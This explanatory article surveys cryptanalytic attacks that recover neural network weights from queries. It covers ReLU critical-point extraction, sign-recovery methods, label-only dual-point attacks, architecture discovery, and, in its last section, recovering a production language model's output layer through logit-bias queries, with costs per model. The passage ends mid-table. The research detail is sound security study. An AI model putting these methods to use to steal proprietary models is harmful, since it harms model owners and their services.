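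A unit that never switches has no critical points. It contributes nothing if it is always off, and if it is always on, it behaves linearly, so the next layer of the copy can absorb it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found some always-off units in a trained image classifier, but no always-on ones.

In practice the copy is only approximately equivalent. A copy f̂ is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to f if

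Pr[|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for inputs x drawn from a stated set. With δ = 0, ε is a bound on the worst-case error.

### The attack step by step

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats extraction as an attack on a cipher. A cipher encodes messages with a secret key, and cryptanalysts try to work out the key by encoding messages they choose. Here the weights are the key. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that resist such attacks, whereas people design neural networks to be accurate.

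The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and their sizes. The attack has five steps:

1. Search along random lines through the input space for critical points.
2. At each one, measure how the slope changes in many input directions, which gives the unit's weights up to a common factor.
3. Match the critical points that belong to the same unit.
4. Work out the sign of each unit's common factor.
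5. Treat the recovered layer as known, "peel it off" and repeat the steps on the next layer.

To find a bend between two points on a line, the attacker measures the network's output and slope at both points, extends a straight line from each, and computes where they cross. If the network's output at the crossing matches the predicted value, the attacker records the crossing as a critical point. If it doesn't, the interval contains several bends, and the attacker splits it in half.

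The check can pass at a point where the function has no bend. In the one-input example, the lines from x = 0 and x = 3 cross at x = 0.2, where the predicted and true outputs are both −1.8. When two bends go in opposite directions, the lines always cross outside the stretch between the bends, and the crossing can land on one of the straight pieces. Carlini and colleagues found such errors rare in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also compared the slopes on both sides of the crossing, which catches this error because both slopes are 1. The attacker then splits the interval at 1.5 and finds the true bends at 0.5 and 2.

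For the second step, suppose that a network has two inputs and that one of its hidden units contributes 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The point (1, 2) is a critical point of this unit. Three queries are enough to measure the jump in slope along a direction e:

f(x + εe) − 2f(x) + f(x − εe) = ε × jump

The jump is 6 along x₁ and 3 along x₂, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Along the diagonal (1, 1) the jump is 3. It would be 9 if the two weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The weights are therefore some multiple of (2, −1), and later papers call this set of ratios the unit's signature. Since the unit's value is zero at (1, 2), its bias must be zero.

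### Matching points and reaching deeper layers

A line through the input space passes through critical points from every layer, and the attacker can't tell at first which layer each one comes from. Two critical points from the same first-layer unit give the same ratios. A unit in a deeper layer gives different ratios at different points, because its ratios depend on which earlier units are active. The ratios that recur therefore belong to the first layer. For N units, the attacker needs well over N log N critical points to find each unit at least twice.

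Once an attacker knows the first layer, she can compute its output for any input, but she can't change the output of one first-layer unit at a time. Instead, she moves the input by small steps in random directions, computes how each step changes the first layer's output, and solves a system of linear equations for the weights into a second-layer unit.

About half of the first-layer units are usually off at any given point, and their weights don't appear in the equations. The attacker therefore combines partial results from several critical points. For example, suppose one point gives (2, −1, ?) and another gives (?, 3, −6). Dividing the second by −3 makes the shared entry agree, and the merged weights are (2, −1, 2). Two results that share only one entry can always be scaled to match, so the attacker needs at least two shared entries to check that the results belong to the same unit. The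 last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can solve for it directly.

Small errors grow quickly from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues estimated the first layer's weights with an error of about 10⁻⁶, but the error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer and could make the third impossible to recover. They reduced the errors by using the estimated weights to predict each unit's critical points, searching nearby for the true ones, and solving for the weights again. This lowered the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

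| Inputs | Hidden units, layer by layer | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 (3.0 million) | 2^−25 |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 (371,000) | 2^−40.4 |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 (228,000) | 2^−23.4 |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 420 | 2^17.1 (140,000) | 2^−38.7 |

The attack on the largest network, which classifies handwritten digits, took less than an hour and had a worst-case error of 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. An earlier attack that the paper uses for comparison needed fewer queries on this network, but its error could exceed 30.

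The network with 100,480 parameters has only one hidden layer. All but 128 of its weights connect the inputs to that layer, and the attacker has full control over those inputs. The networks with two or three hidden layers were much smaller, mostly because of the fourth step.

### Why the signs took exponential time

The attacker has to know whether a unit computes max(0, z) or max(0, −z) before she can move on to the next layer. If the layers' widths decrease fast enough, she can find input changes that raise or lower z without changing the other units in the layer. She tries both changes from a critical point, where z = 0. Only the change that switches the unit on affects the output, which reveals the sign.

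Most networks don't shrink enough for this. At any one input, many units are off, so small changes to the input can move the values in deeper layers in only a limited number of independent directions. In a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each, Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured an average of 127 such directions after the first layer, 80 after the second and 68 from the fourth layer on.

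Carlini and colleagues therefore tried every combination of signs in a layer. To test a combination, they collected many critical points of one unit in the next layer by following the surface on which that unit is zero. This surface changes direction wherever an earlier unit switches. If the signs are right, a single linear equation fits all these points. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of units, but the computation doubles with each unit added. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

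Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three methods whose running time grows only as a polynomial of the network's size.

The first method works where the attacker still has enough control, usually in the first two layers. She makes several small changes to an input and records how the output responds. She already knows how each change moves every unit, except for the unit's sign, so she can solve linear equations for each unit's influence on the output. A unit with no influence is off at that input, and knowing whether a unit is on or off gives its sign. For a layer of 256 units, the method took 257 queries and about 16 seconds.

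The second method, neuron wiggling, is statistical. At a critical point of the target unit, the attacker picks the small input change that moves this unit as much as possible relative to the others, and applies it in both directions. The unit passes the change on in one direction and blocks it in the other, so the output should change more on the active side.

For example, if the target unit contributes 5 to the output when active and the other units together contribute 1, moving in one direction changes the output by 6 and moving in the other changes it by −1. The larger change correctly identifies the side where the unit is active. If the other units contribute −3, the changes are 2 and 3, and the attacker picks the wrong side. When the contributions have opposite signs, the test works only if the target's is more than twice as large as the others' combined. The attacker therefore repeats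 the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result.

Controlling fewer directions weakens the signal only gradually. In a simplified calculation by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, controlling d directions instead of n multiplies the signal by √(d/n). With 68 directions for 256 units, the signal is about half as strong as with full control.

The third method applies to the last hidden layer, where wiggling is less reliable. The weights that connect this layer to the output are the same for every input, so a unit with a very small output weight gives a weak signal at all 200 points. The attacker instead measures each unit's output weight from the size of its bends, then solves linear equations for all the signs at once.

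### What the CIFAR-10 experiment did and did not run

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on a fully connected classifier for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Its accuracy was 52.49%, typical for this type of network on CIFAR-10. They used the first method on the first two layers, wiggling on layers three to seven, and the third method on the last.

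Wiggling gave the right sign for every unit in layers three to six. In layer seven, it gave the wrong sign for three of the 256 units, all decided by narrow majorities. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that using more critical points would correct such errors.

The experiment recovered only the signs and assumed the signatures were already known, so it was not a full extraction of 1.2 million parameters from queries. The reported total of 32 minutes is an estimate for a 256-core computer that processes all the units in a layer at once. At the measured speeds, wiggling the units in layers three to seven one at a time would take about 87 hours.

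Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran both parts of the attack in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and found that recovering the signatures was now the main obstacle. Signature recovery takes longer in deeper layers because the attacker needs critical points that together activate every unit in the previous layer. It was also much slower on networks trained on handwritten digits than on the paper's "random" models, so tests on artificial networks can make the attack look easier than it is. For many networks, testing more critical points didn't make the uncertain signs any clearer.

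### How deep a full extraction now goes

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, explain why earlier attempts failed to get past the third layer. One reason is that the equations for a signature may not determine all the weights. If an input gives the attacker 68 directions but 100 units in the previous layer are active, there are at most 68 independent equations for 100 unknown weights. The older attack returned a wrong signature in such cases. Liu and colleagues add equations until the system has a unique solution.

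The other reason is that signatures from deeper layers can look like the target layer's. Carlini and colleagues had assumed that deeper units would give inconsistent results and so be easy to discard. Liu and colleagues filter out these deeper signatures with a strategy that depends on the network. To recover the signs, they combine two methods from Canales-Martínez and colleagues to avoid relying on uncertain votes.

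One paper reports the first polynomial-time extraction that goes all the way from queries to weights. The attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. The reconstructed network's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space, but may be larger on the other 27%.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Units per layer | What the attacker recovered |
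|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 128 | An equivalent network |
| Carlini and colleagues | 3 | 10 to 20 | An equivalent network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 | 256 | Signs, with the signatures given |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 8 | Almost all weights |

The networks that Liu and colleagues attacked are deep but extremely narrow, with at most 16 units per layer. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 25,000 weights, all but 456 of which lead into the first layer. Polynomial time means that the computation required grows at a manageable rate, but nobody has yet shown that the whole attack works on a network as wide as the one whose signs Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered.

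Carlini and colleagues used a single output number, while *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses several outputs at once to recover signatures. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the layer sizes in advance.

### Other activation functions

Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise linearity the only assumption their attack needed. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid has no bends, so it has no critical points to search for. Extraction may still be possible by other means. Liu and colleagues note that Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a sigmoid network determine its architecture and weights, up to trivial changes. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites an August 2026 conference paper by Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues on extracting networks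 with non-linear activations.

Other activation functions with bends are closer to ReLU. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant that multiplies negative numbers by a learned slope s, assumed to be between 0 and 1, instead of replacing them with zero. The bends remain, but each jump in slope is multiplied by 1 − s. If both units in the one-input example had s = 0.25, the jump at 0.5 would be 4.5 instead of 6.

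Recovering signatures still works on the same principle, but the older sign methods work less well. Because units no longer block signals, changing one unit's value affects the output in both directions, so the attacker can't look for the direction with no effect. Wiggling also becomes less reliable.

Chen and colleagues recover the sign and s together by comparing the network's linear functions on both sides of a bend. The target unit passes on its full value on one side and only the fraction s on the other, so the comparison gives the size of s and shows which side is negative. They used one core of an ordinary computer to run the complete attack on several networks, including some trained on handwritten digits. They also found that recovering weights from slope changes fails when a layer is much wider than the one before it, which also limits the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

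Leaky ReLU is like PReLU, except that its slope for negative inputs is fixed in advance. In the working draft *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared it with ReLU. On their largest artificial network, they recovered the weight directions of 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. A likely reason is that inactive Leaky ReLU units still pass on part of every change, so the attacker keeps more control over deeper layers. The advantage didn't hold for every architecture and layer.

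These experiments used gradients, hidden activations and true weights that an attacker wouldn't have, so the results don't extend full extraction to new networks. Biswas and colleagues then completed the network by training it on the original model's labels. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs for two small artificial networks, but on only 56% and 58% for two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

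A copy can have wrong weights and still make nearly the same predictions as the original network. When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the true weights in the search for signs, they recovered the signs less accurately, but the copy's predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

### The access the attacker needs

The attack works only if the attacker can choose the inputs freely. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest that, given a fixed set of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether a network with three units could have produced them is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems.

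The inputs must also be real numbers that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. An attacker can't do this with an image service that accepts only 8-bit pixel values, because the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list text inputs and transformers, the architecture behind language models, among the problems they left open.

The outputs can be logits or, in some cases, probabilities. Probabilities can work because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, which is also piecewise linear. Chen and colleagues extended their attack to services that return only the m highest probabilities, and found that the value of m made little difference.

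Precision is a stricter requirement. Suppose a service rounds the output of the one-input example to two decimals, and the attacker measures the jumps in slope with a step of ε = 0.001. Near the first bend, she receives −1.50, −1.50 and −1.49, and computes a jump of 10 instead of 6. Near the second, she receives 8.99, 9.00 and 9.01, and computes a jump of 0 instead of −1.

With a step of 0.1, she would get both jumps exactly right. The bends in this example are 1.5 apart, so a step of that size easily fits between them. In a network with thousands of units, a larger step is more likely to cross another unit's bend, which would mix the two units' jumps in one measurement. The step therefore has to be large enough to limit the effect of rounding but small enough to avoid neighboring bends.

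Random noise has a similar effect, but the attacker can average it out if the service adds fresh noise to every answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the attacker uses a step of 0.001, estimating a jump with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 60,000 repetitions of each query. Carlini and colleagues call adding noise, returning only the label, and detecting the attack promising defences, and say that any of them would easily break their method.

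The original attack and its successors assume that the network uses 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. Common 16-bit formats keep 8 or 11, fewer than the roughly 20 in Carlini and colleagues' initial estimates of the first layer's weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the attacks don't apply to its own convolutional networks, which are larger and use 16-bit arithmetic. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had argued that their attack works on convolutional networks without modification, because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't solve the problems of precision and size.

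Limited precision may still be a weak defence against an attacker who adapts. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested rounding against extraction attacks on simpler models. Rounding class probabilities to two or three decimals made solving equations for the weights less accurate, but this still worked far better than training a copy on labels. Rounding did much more damage to the attack on decision trees that return class probabilities.

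Defences that don't rely on rounding can also be defeated. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats one by changing how the attacker groups results that belong to the same unit.

### How critical points differ from adversarial examples

A critical point doesn't have to produce a wrong answer. In the one-input example, the slope changes at x = 0.5, but the output there is −1.5 and is almost the same just to the left and right. A classifier's label usually stays the same too, because a critical point is where a hidden unit switches between "on" and "off", not where two classes tie, as they do at a boundary input.

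Critical points also don't have to resemble natural data, so an attacker who wants weights can search along any line, whereas an adversarial image has to stay close to a real one. Carlini and colleagues measured their copies' errors on inputs whose length was up to the number of input values, which they considered enough to reach both sides of every unit. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, that limit is 784, while an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28. Canales-Martínez and colleagues started their searches from CIFAR-10 images, but the method doesn't require it.

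An attack can succeed with a single adversarial example, but extraction needs critical points for every hidden unit that affects the output. An attacker who has extracted an equivalent copy of the network can compute its gradients and use white-box methods to build adversarial examples. These also work on the original, because both networks give the same outputs.

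## Recovering weights from labels alone

Attacks on numeric outputs find critical points by measuring where the slope of the output changes. In the hard-label setting, the service returns only the model's top class, which is the same on both sides of almost every critical point, so the attacker can't measure slopes or see critical points directly. Earlier work on extraction therefore treated label-only answers as a defence, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

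The attacker can still find the decision boundary, because the label changes there. A single point on it shows only that the two highest logits are equal, which doesn't reveal anything about a particular hidden unit. The boundary's shape is more informative. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the logits are linear functions of the input, so the boundary is flat. It usually bends where it crosses a unit's critical points.

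*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that recovers the weights from inputs called dual points, which are both on the decision boundary and at a critical point.

### Following the boundary to a bend

Suppose a classifier with two inputs answers "cat" when the following margin is positive and "dog" otherwise:

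m = x₁ + x₂ − 3 + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

Its hidden unit switches on the line x₂ = 2x₁. Where the unit is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 3, so the boundary is a slanted line. Where it is on, the margin is 3x₁ − 3, so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. The two lines meet at (1, 2), which is the dual point. The attacker finds it as follows:

1. Take two inputs with different labels, such as (0, 0) for dog and (3, 3) for cat, and repeatedly halve the interval between them. This leads to the boundary point (1, 1).
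2. Step away in a random direction and search again, which gives a second boundary point, such as (1, 1.2).
3. Continue along the line through the two points. At (1, 1.5), the label is still dog just to the left and cat just to the right. At (1, 2.1), it is cat on both sides, so the boundary has bent away. Narrowing down the place gives (1, 2).
4. Find the boundary again beyond the bend, for example at (0.9, 2.1).
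5. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. To do this, change one coordinate slightly and search for the change in another coordinate that leads back to the boundary.

The last step takes the most queries because it needs a binary search for nearly every input coordinate. An image with 3,072 values requires more than 6,000 searches per dual point.

Label-only adversarial attacks follow the boundary in much the same way. HopSkipJump, for example, starts with a binary search between two differently labelled inputs and estimates the boundary's direction from labels. It then moves towards the boundary point closest to the original image. If that image is the dog at (0, 0), the attack would move from (1, 1) down to (1, 0) and return an input just beyond it, which the classifier labels a cat. An attacker who wants the weights moves up to (1, 2) instead and measures how the boundary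 turns.

At the end of the walk, HopSkipJump therefore measures the distance from the original image, while the extraction attack measures the change in the boundary's direction. Extraction also needs more precise directions. A rough direction is enough for HopSkipJump because its next binary search returns it to the boundary, but extraction uses the directions in the equations for the weights, so any error in them becomes an error in the weights.

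### From bends to weights

In the example, the gradient of the margin is (1, 1) where the unit is off and (3, 0) where it is on. The difference, (2, −1), is the unit's weight vector. But labels reveal only the direction of each gradient, not its length. The attacker knows the gradients only as unknown multiples of (1, 1) and (1, 0), and any vector can be written as a combination of these two.

A second dual point of the same unit resolves this. Suppose the boundary between "cat" and a third class also bends at (2, 4) because of that unit. The line through (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 2x₁ − x₂ = 0, so the unit's weights are a multiple of (2, −1) and its bias is zero.

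In higher-dimensional input spaces, each dual point gives more information. Two flat stretches of boundary in a d-dimensional input space meet in a flat set of d − 2 dimensions, and every point in that set is a critical point of the unit. Carlini and colleagues compare this to finding a plane from lines that lie in it. It takes two different lines to fix the plane, because it can still rotate around a single line. The same idea can be used to test whether two dual points belong to the same unit, because two random lines in three-dimensional space almost never lie in a common plane.

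For deeper layers, the attacker uses the layers she has recovered to convert each flat set into the inputs of the next layer. As in the numeric attack, she has to combine partial results from several points for each unit.

The bend doesn't show on which side the unit is on. For every input,

x₁ + x₂ − 3 + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − 3 + max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)

so the same boundary fits a unit that is on to the right of its critical line and one that is on to the left. To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues walk along the boundary in both directions from a dual point, until another bend shows that a unit in a later layer has switched. On the side where the target unit is on, its changing value adds to the changes in the layer's other units. Later units therefore tend to change faster and switch sooner, so the shorter walk probably lies on the "on" side. The attacker ignores bends caused by earlier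 layers, which she can recognise because she knows their weights. In the last hidden layer, where no later unit can switch, she walks until a third class takes over.

This test is often wrong at a single dual point. In the third layer of the network that Carlini and colleagues tested, later units moved faster on the "on" side at 82% of dual points on average across units, but at only 59% for the least favourable unit. The attacker therefore takes a majority vote over many dual points. If one side wins 55% of the votes, she needs about 1,000 votes to be 99% confident.

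### What the CIFAR-10 experiment ran

The earlier attack by Chen, Dong and colleagues used a polynomial number of queries but tried every combination of signs. It worked only on classifiers with two classes, and their largest networks had four hidden units.

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Their vote gave the right sign for all 832 units, although 13 needed a second run. They usually recovered the weights to at least 18 bits. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours, and they estimated another 8.5 hours for the signs.

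However, the experiment was not an extraction from labels alone, because it used information that an attacker wouldn't have.

| Part of the attack | What an attacker has to do | What the experiment did |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary directions | Run a binary search for each coordinate | Computed them from the network's weights |
| Grouping dual points by unit | Compare all pairs, which could take weeks | Left this out of the running time and checked the method afterwards |
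| Earlier layers | Use recovered weights, including their errors | Used the true weights |
| Signs | Find the dual points and boundary directions first | Started with both already known |

The experiment shows that each part can work on a network of this size, but it doesn't show that the parts work together. The polynomial-time claim relies on a count of the steps and on assumptions about how trained networks behave, such as that the search finds enough dual points for every unit, so it is not a theorem about all networks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can't recover a unit that has no effect on the boundary's shape.

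Biswas and colleagues later built on the published code and found that it reads logits, gradients, hidden activations and true weights. When they stopped it from using the gap between logits to detect the boundary, the number of weight directions it recovered on a small ReLU network fell from 142 of 256 to 24. This suggests that the code's success depends on information beyond labels, but the test covered only one implementation, and a better label-only search might recover many more directions.

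Grouping the dual points is another obstacle. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of dual points, and the computation needed for each comparison grows with the cube of the layer's width. They replace the geometric test with an algebraic one to reduce the running time.

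### Units that almost never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes the assumption that an attacker can find dual points for every unit with a polynomial number of queries. A unit produces dual points only if some of the attacker's inputs turn it on and others turn it off.

They trained fully connected networks with 20 layers of up to 256 units on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They then fed the networks random Gaussian inputs and recorded how often each unit was on. Among the units that switched least in each layer, the probability of the rarer state fell roughly exponentially with depth. In the tenth layer, the number of dual points they found for a unit was proportional to its probability of switching. If that probability halves from one layer to the next, the attacker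 needs twice as many dual points with each additional layer to find the rarest units.

An attacker can miss a unit that is always off without harm, but a unit that is always on keeps passing values to the next layer. Missing it is like leaving a relevant variable out of a regression, because the estimates for the remaining variables absorb part of its effect. Ito and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error in the next layer's weight directions. The error would disappear if the missing unit's changes were uncorrelated with those of the next unit's other inputs, but there is no reason to expect this in a trained network.

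To measure the error, they left out one always-on unit in the ninth layer and recovered the tenth. The error fell at first as they used more dual points, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, recovers the missing information from dual points in the next layer. An always-on unit outputs a linear function of its inputs, so its effect appears in the critical points of the units that receive its output. The copy matches the original as long as the units that seemed always on or always off stay that way.

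The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as success. Recovering the exact weights of a unit that switches once in a billion inputs may take an impractical number of queries, but a copy can be right on nearly all inputs without those weights. The evidence for exponential growth is also experimental, and it comes from drawing random inputs to networks much deeper than the one Carlini and colleagues attacked. A search for inputs that switch a particular unit might do better, but it would require some knowledge of that unit's weights.

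Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete label-only extraction to their paper. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the target as an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Its weights are orthogonal instead of trained, and its biases make each hidden unit active for about half of the inputs. The extraction shows that the steps can run together from labels, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the network's design rules out units that rarely switch.

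### Complete extractions of small trained networks

In the same paper, Ito and colleagues extract trained networks from labels alone. They replace the walks used for sign recovery with a calculation on the boundary directions the attacker already has. In the two-input example, the cosine between the weight vector (2, −1) and the boundary's perpendicular is 0.32 on the "off" side and 0.89 on the "on" side. It is larger on the "on" side because the margin's gradient includes the unit's own weights only where the unit is on. Across many dual points, the cosine therefore varies more on the "on" side.

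The basic comparison becomes unreliable in deeper layers because the earlier layers stretch some directions much more than others. Ito and colleagues correct for this distortion. With 50 dual points per unit and no further queries, the corrected method found the right sign for 506 of 510 units in a digit classifier with hidden layers of 128 units.

The complete attack worked on four smaller networks, each with hidden layers of 16 units.

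| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every hidden unit except those active for at most 1% of random inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest that these missing units and numerical errors may explain the remaining disagreements. The network with the lowest agreement had no missing units, so numerical error is the more likely cause there. They measured agreement on random Gaussian inputs, and units that are rarely active on those inputs might be active more often on real pictures.

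Collecting dual points took almost all the queries, at roughly 265,000 per point. The numeric attack from 2020 needed only 3 million queries for a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters, although that network had just one hidden layer. The four-layer networks here have about 13,500 parameters and took nearly 1,800 times as many queries. If the number of queries per dual point grows in proportion to the number of inputs, collecting a million dual points on the CIFAR-10 network would take about a trillion queries. Returning only labels therefore doesn't fully prevent extraction, but it greatly increases the number of queries needed.

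None of the four networks had an always-on unit, so these experiments didn't test how well the full attack works on a network that has one. They also relied on the usual assumptions of high-precision arithmetic, unrestricted inputs and a known architecture.

### Finding the architecture as well

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, from September 2026, removes the last of these assumptions for services that return numeric outputs. The attacker starts by guessing that a layer has one unit, runs part of the extraction, and increases the guess until the results fit.

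An attacker can detect a wrong guess at the number of units in a layer. If the guess is too high, each weight vector recovered for the next layer ends in one zero per nonexistent unit, so guessing 12 units for a layer of 10 produces two zeros. If the guess is too low, the sign test fails. That test holds the layer's other units fixed, which the attacker can't do for units she doesn't know about, so the output changes in both directions instead of one. A separate test identifies the last hidden layer, where a unit's effect on the output has the same strength at every critical point. The paper reports complete attacks on a range of ReLU networks.

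For services that return only labels, the extended version of Carlini and colleagues' paper suggests a simpler approach. The attacker counts the groups of dual points in a layer to find its width, and has reached the last hidden layer when no unexplained dual points remain. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* describes this as a theoretical proposal not yet demonstrated on a deep network. The count would also miss units that never switch.

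### An input that asks about the network

An attacker who wants to know only one fact about the architecture may not need to recover any weights. Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, build a single image whose label reveals a fact about the classifier, such as whether it uses max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image.

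They first train many digit classifiers of their own, some with max-pooling and some without. They then use gradient descent to find an image x that minimises

average over classifiers k of loss(fₖ(x), yₖ)

where fₖ is classifier k, and yₖ is the label "1" if it has max-pooling and "0" if it doesn't. Finally, they send the image to an unknown classifier. If the answer is "1", the classifier probably uses max-pooling.

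A targeted adversarial attack minimises the same kind of loss, but its target is one chosen wrong label. Here the target label depends on the classifier and is used only to convey information about the network, so the image can resemble any digit or none.

The attacker needs white-box access to their own classifiers to build the image, but needs only one label from one query to use it. A digit classifier has ten labels, so one image can distinguish at most ten values of a property. The method also depends on the unknown classifier resembling those used to build the image. A classifier that differs in some respect other than the property may return "1" for an unrelated reason, or a label such as "7" that has no assigned meaning.

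## Recovering a language model's output layer

The extraction attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to large language models, for reasons given in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). A language model takes whole tokens as input, so an attacker can't change a prompt by a tiny amount to measure a slope. It also uses attention, normalisation layers and activation functions other than ReLU, which those attacks can't handle. It is thousands of times larger, and its interface returns numbers of limited precision, or only sampled text. The paper's attack starts at the last layer and recovers only that layer, whereas the ReLU attacks start at the first layer and work forwards.

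### Why logits span so few dimensions

A language model's last step is linear. For a prompt p, the earlier layers compute a hidden vector g(p) of h numbers, and the output layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix W with one row per token:

z(p) = W g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, so the logits from any number of prompts span at most h dimensions.

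Here is a model with five tokens and h = 2. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, g = (2, 1) | Logit, g = (1, 3) | Logit, g = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (−2, 0) | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| E | (0, −2) | −2 | −6 | 2 |

The third column of logits is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the attacker can infer that h is 2.

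Real logits contain rounding errors, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition to estimate how many dimensions they span. This writes the matrix of collected logits as Q = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of dimensions that Q spans. In the example, the singular values are 10.2, 7.1 and 0, so Q spans two dimensions. Rounding would turn the zero into a small positive number, so the attacker counts the singular values before the sharpest drop.

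The same decomposition gives the output layer, because the first h columns of UΣ equal WG for some unknown h-by-h matrix G. In the example, the first two columns of logits already serve as such a copy. They give token A the row (2, 1), B the row (1, 3) and C the row (3, 4). C's row is the sum of A's and B's, as in the true W, but A's and B's rows are no longer perpendicular. More queries can't determine G, because

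W g = (WG)(G⁻¹g)

and different earlier layers could have produced G⁻¹g. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer.

The prompts need no optimisation. Carlini and colleagues used random ones, and almost any varied set works as long as the hidden vectors span all h dimensions. A critical point or a border input is informative because of where it lies, whereas this method relies on having more than h prompts and, for each prompt, output scores for more than h tokens.

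Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models. For five of them, the estimate of h was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because the hidden vectors occupied only 757 dimensions at the model's default precision. With the best G, the typical error in a recovered weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

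### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Services return log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus a number that depends on the prompt. Subtracting the average log-probability from each one removes that number. For the first prompt in the example, the log-probabilities are −1.41, −2.41, −0.41, −7.41 and −5.41. Their average is −3.41, and subtracting it gives the original logits, 2, 1, 3, −4 and −2. This recovers the logits exactly only because they add up to zero in the example. In general, the attacker learns how far each logit is from the average logit.

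In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but it also accepted a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the service adds to the logit of a chosen token. An attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens to bring them into the top five, next to the token R that was already first. For each of the four,

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where y stands for the returned log-probabilities. In the example, a bias of 10 raises token D from −4 to 6, which is 3 above token C. Subtracting the 10 gives the true difference of −7. Repeating this for four new tokens at a time gives all the logits for a prompt.

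With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
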